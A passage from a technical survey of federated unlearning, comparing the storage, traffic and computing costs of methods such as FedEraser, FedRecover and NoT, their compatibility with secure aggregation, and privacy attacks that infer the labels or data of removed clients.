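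FedRecover saves every round and the global models, so it needs 94 GB for the smaller model. The number of clients affects storage even more. Cao and colleagues estimate that ResNet-20, which has only about 0.27 million parameters, would need 100 TB for a million clients that each take part in 100 rounds. With 11.2 million parameters, the same federation would need about 4,500 TB.

Khalil and colleagues found FedEraser's storage impractical for ResNet-18 even with ten clients, probably because they trained for much longer. Retraining their ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 used 1.23 TB of traffic, which corresponds to about 1,500 rounds if that figure includes both uploads and downloads. Saving every round would take nearly 700 GB. They also say subtraction with distillation needs an impractical amount of storage, but its running totals would take only 0.45 GB.

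Compression helps the methods that do need a full history. Lang and colleagues show that MEDU's share of the original storage is at most

(clients saved per round / all clients) × (1 + log₂ P) / (L × bits per weight)

Here L is the number of weights that MEDU rounds together and P is the number of grid points available. Saving half the clients and rounding pairs of weights to 16 grid points would take ½ × 5/64, or about 4%, of the original storage, reducing 45 GB to less than 2 GB. *Scalable Federated Unlearning via Isolated and Coded Sharding* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) instead divides the clients into isolated shards, so that each request affects fewer clients, and compresses the stored parameters across shards.

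Loss approximation usually stores nothing during training but needs memory for the curvature when an unlearning request arrives. For a model with 11.2 million parameters, a diagonal Fisher matrix takes 45 MB, the same as the model, while a full Hessian takes about 500 TB. For a billion parameters, the diagonal Fisher matrix takes 4 GB and the full Hessian takes 4 million TB.

### Computing, traffic and recovery

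The next table applies the formulas to the same example. Each recovery round costs 19 client-rounds and 1.7 GB of traffic.

| Method | Storage | Client-rounds | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 0 | 1,900 | 170 GB |
| FedEraser (Δt = 2, r = 0.5) | 45 GB | 475 | 85 GB |
| FedRecover (default settings) | 94 GB | 608 | 54 GB |
| Subtraction | 0.9 GB | 0 | 0 |
| NoT, 44 to 96 recovery rounds | 0 | 836 to 1,824 | 75 to 163 GB |
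| Newton step, no recovery | 0 | target client's work only | 0.09 GB |
| Ascent, 10 recovery rounds | 0 | 190, plus the ascent | 17 GB |

FedRecover saves less here than in its own tests because its 20 warm-up rounds and five final rounds are fixed regardless of the length of training. Clients have to help in at least 32 of the 100 rounds, so the saving is at most 68%, compared with 88% in the tests. The server estimates the other updates, and each estimate takes about 200 million multiplications with the printed algorithm, which never builds an M × M matrix. Cao and colleagues describe the computation per estimate as proportional to M² times the number of saved pairs, but that would mean about 250 trillion operations here, so the M² looks like a mistake.

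NoT's removal step takes almost no computation and sends no data, so fine-tuning accounts for nearly all of the method's computation and traffic. The range in the table assumes that NoT needs 44% to 96% of the traffic of retraining, as it did in Khalil and colleagues' main tests. Their vision transformer still needed about 0.8 TB of traffic to recover, compared with 1.76 TB for retraining. Li, Chu and colleagues criticise NoT for relying on fine-tuning.

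The traffic from reverse training depends on which clients take part. Ordinary gradient ascent involves only the target client until recovery starts, but FedOSD needs a gradient from every client in every unlearning round, which comes to 1.8 GB per round in this example. FedOSD was tested with an allowance of 100 unlearning rounds, which would generate more traffic here than full retraining. That allowance is more reasonable for the model used in the test, which had trained for 2,000 rounds.

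*Federated Unlearning Made Practical* (2025) proposes a version called PUF that needs far fewer resources. The target client trains as usual, and either the client or the server flips the sign of the resulting update and scales it. In the running example, this gives the same first step as gradient ascent, from 4 to 1. PUF can handle several clients' requests in the same round, and the clients need no new training procedure.

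### Conditions that exclude a family

A method's cost matters only if the method can run. This table shows which families can still be used under five common conditions, with the main exceptions.

| Condition | Stored history | Weight manipulation | Loss approximation | Reverse training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target client has left or deleted its data | Yes | Yes, except MoDe and class pruning | Yes, if the remaining clients supply the gradients | No, unless a synthetic copy exists |
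| Secure aggregation hides individual updates | No, except SIFU and Starfish | Yes, except S2U | Yes, if the remaining clients' combined gradient is enough | Yes, except FedOSD and SFU |
| Server kept no history | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Remaining clients are offline | Only plain replay, subtraction and FedRecovery | No, except FedAU if prepared in advance | Only a single Newton step | Removal only, without recovery |
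| Requests arrive often | Subtraction; otherwise in batches | In batches | Newton steps, but errors add up | PUF; otherwise in batches |

Jeong and colleagues warn that even a method that can run without the target client may not remove every trace of a client that has already left.

Secure aggregation lets the server learn the sum of the clients' updates but not the individual ones. *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2023) describes the usual approach, in which each client adds a secret number to its update and the secret numbers cancel out in the total. In round three of the running example, the clients' updates are −1.5, −0.5 and +3.5. If their secret numbers are 7, −3 and −4, the server receives 5.5, −3.5 and −0.5. These add up to 1.5, so the average is still 0.5, but the server has no record of client three's +3.5 to correct or subtract.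 (Real systems use large random numbers and keep only the remainder after division by a fixed number.)

Methods that need only an average across clients still work under secure aggregation. These include NoT, whose fine-tuning consists of ordinary training rounds, and FedMemPrune, whose server ranks weights by the average gradient. FedOSD is incompatible because it needs each client's gradient separately. SFU requires clients to send the inputs to each layer, which would reveal more than the individual updates that secure aggregation hides.

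*EFU* (2025) goes further and hides unlearning from the server. Clients encrypt their updates and tie them to a particular round's aggregation, so the server cannot alter or skip an unlearning update, or tell it apart from a learning one. This protects a departing client from an uncooperative server, but it also prevents the server from screening out an attacker who presents sabotage as unlearning.

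When erasure requests are frequent, waiting and retraining once can take less traffic than running FedEraser for each request. If two of the 20 clients leave one after the other, two FedEraser runs take 166 GB and one retraining run takes 161 GB, although retraining needs about twice the computing. If ten leave, ten FedEraser runs take about 650 GB and one retraining run takes 90 GB. But an operator can't wait indefinitely, because European law requires erasure without undue delay.

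FedEraser's history also goes out of date after the first removal, because the saved updates come from a training run that included the removed client. To remove a second client, the server has to leave out both clients when it rebuilds the model, or use corrected updates saved from the first rebuild as a new history.

NoT is well suited to removing several clients at once. Khalil and colleagues tested it by removing one, five and nine of ten clients, and each time its results stayed close to those of retraining with little communication. The computation FCU needed rose sharply with the number of clients removed, because FCU processes the data to be forgotten.

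### What removal can reveal

Stored updates can expose the data they were computed from. Liu, Ye and colleagues point to attacks that recover images pixel by pixel and text word by word from gradients. Cao and colleagues raised the risk of a later break-in, which lasts as long as the operator keeps the history for future requests. An attacker who controls the server before training starts gains nothing extra from the history, since the server receives the updates anyway.

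Removal creates a second risk, which does not depend on stored history. In the running example, the fully trained model is at 4 and the retrained model is at 1. Anyone who knows both values, and that three clients held equal amounts of data, can calculate client three's value:

3 × 4 − 2 × 1 = 10

Unlearning has removed client three from the model but revealed its data in the process. The more accurate the unlearning method, the more accurately it reveals the data. Formal unlearning guarantees don't prevent this, because they are based on closeness to a retrained model, and full retraining reveals client three's value exactly.

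Data is harder to recover from a neural network, but the same comparison still works to some extent. Zhou and Zhu (2025), in *Model Inversion Attack against Federated Unlearning*, consider a server that follows the protocol but records how the model changes during unlearning. The server uses these changes to estimate the gradients of the forgotten data, then reconstructs the data's features or labels. Both defences they explore reduce the model's performance.

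Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Label Inference Attacks against Federated Unlearning*, studied a server that tries to infer only the labels of the removed data by comparing the target client's model and the global model before and after unlearning. They tested FedEraser, rapid retraining and EWC-SGA on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with ten clients. They scored the attack by dividing the number of labels shared by the guessed and true sets by the number of labels in either set.

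| Setting | Score |
|---|---|
| IID data, removal of a class or client | 100% |
| IID data, removal of 1% of a client's records | 62.3% to 93% |
| Non-IID data, all types of removal | 58.5% to 96.4% |

A random guess of three labels out of ten would score about 20%. The middle row is the most worrying, because the deletion is small and would hardly show in the model's overall behaviour. The perfect score for class removal is less surprising, since the new model stops predicting that class. The score for client removal is hard to interpret, because the removed data had only one to three labels, while a client with IID data would normally hold all ten.

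The attack worked on methods from three families, with fairly small differences between them. Wang, Tang and colleagues did not test weight manipulation. In their example of the harm, a patient withdraws medical records and the server then infers the diagnosis.

Outsiders are less of a threat because they rarely have the global models from both before and after removal. *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (2026) notes that the new model normally replaces the old one, but finds that removing a class can still reveal its label to someone without the original training data. In a federation, however, the remaining clients receive both models.

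Handling requests in batches should give some protection, though it would not help a client that leaves alone. If clients two and three left the running example together, the same calculation would reveal only that their values add up to 12.

### Three cases

Suppose five hospitals train the 11.2-million-parameter model and all take part in every round. If a patient asks for erasure, stored updates help little because they can only be used to remove a whole hospital. The hospital can run gradient ascent before deleting the record, or the federation can use rapid retraining, or a Newton step if it trains only a final linear layer. If a whole hospital leaves, stored history and weight manipulation become practical too. Saving every second round takes only 11 GB, but it may require the hospitals to give up secure aggregation. Full retraining with the other four takes 36 GB of traffic, so the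 operator should consider it before accepting an approximation.

With millions of phones, full histories become too large, and many users will have removed the app before anyone processes their request. Secure aggregation would rule out most stored-history methods anyway. Reverse training is possible only if the phone takes part before the user removes the app, for example by sending a flipped update as in PUF. The phone should send it in a round with many others, because secure aggregation can't hide an update that is the only one in the sum. For users who have already left, the operator can use weight manipulation, with recovery as part of normal training, or collect requests and retrain periodically, perhaps with rapid retraining. Ng and colleagues recommend confining deletions to the affected cluster or region of the network, but this works only if the clusters' models were separate from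 the start.

An operator that discovers a poisoned client late can't trust that client to help, which rules out reverse training. A server with a full history can use FedRecover if the remaining clients are online, or subtraction if they are not. Rolling back saves little work if the attacker joined early. In Cao and colleagues' tests, FedRecover still matched retraining in most cases where the detector missed some attackers, but it fell behind under plain averaging when the detector missed 40% or more.

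An operator without a stored history can use NoT or another weight manipulation method if the remaining clients can fine-tune the model. If those clients are offline, the server needs its own clean data. On MNIST, Cao and colleagues needed about 1,000 clean examples to match FedRecover by fine-tuning alone, and the results were much worse when the examples had a different mix of classes from the training data. An operator with no history, no clients and no clean data has no reliable way to repair the model and should withdraw it.
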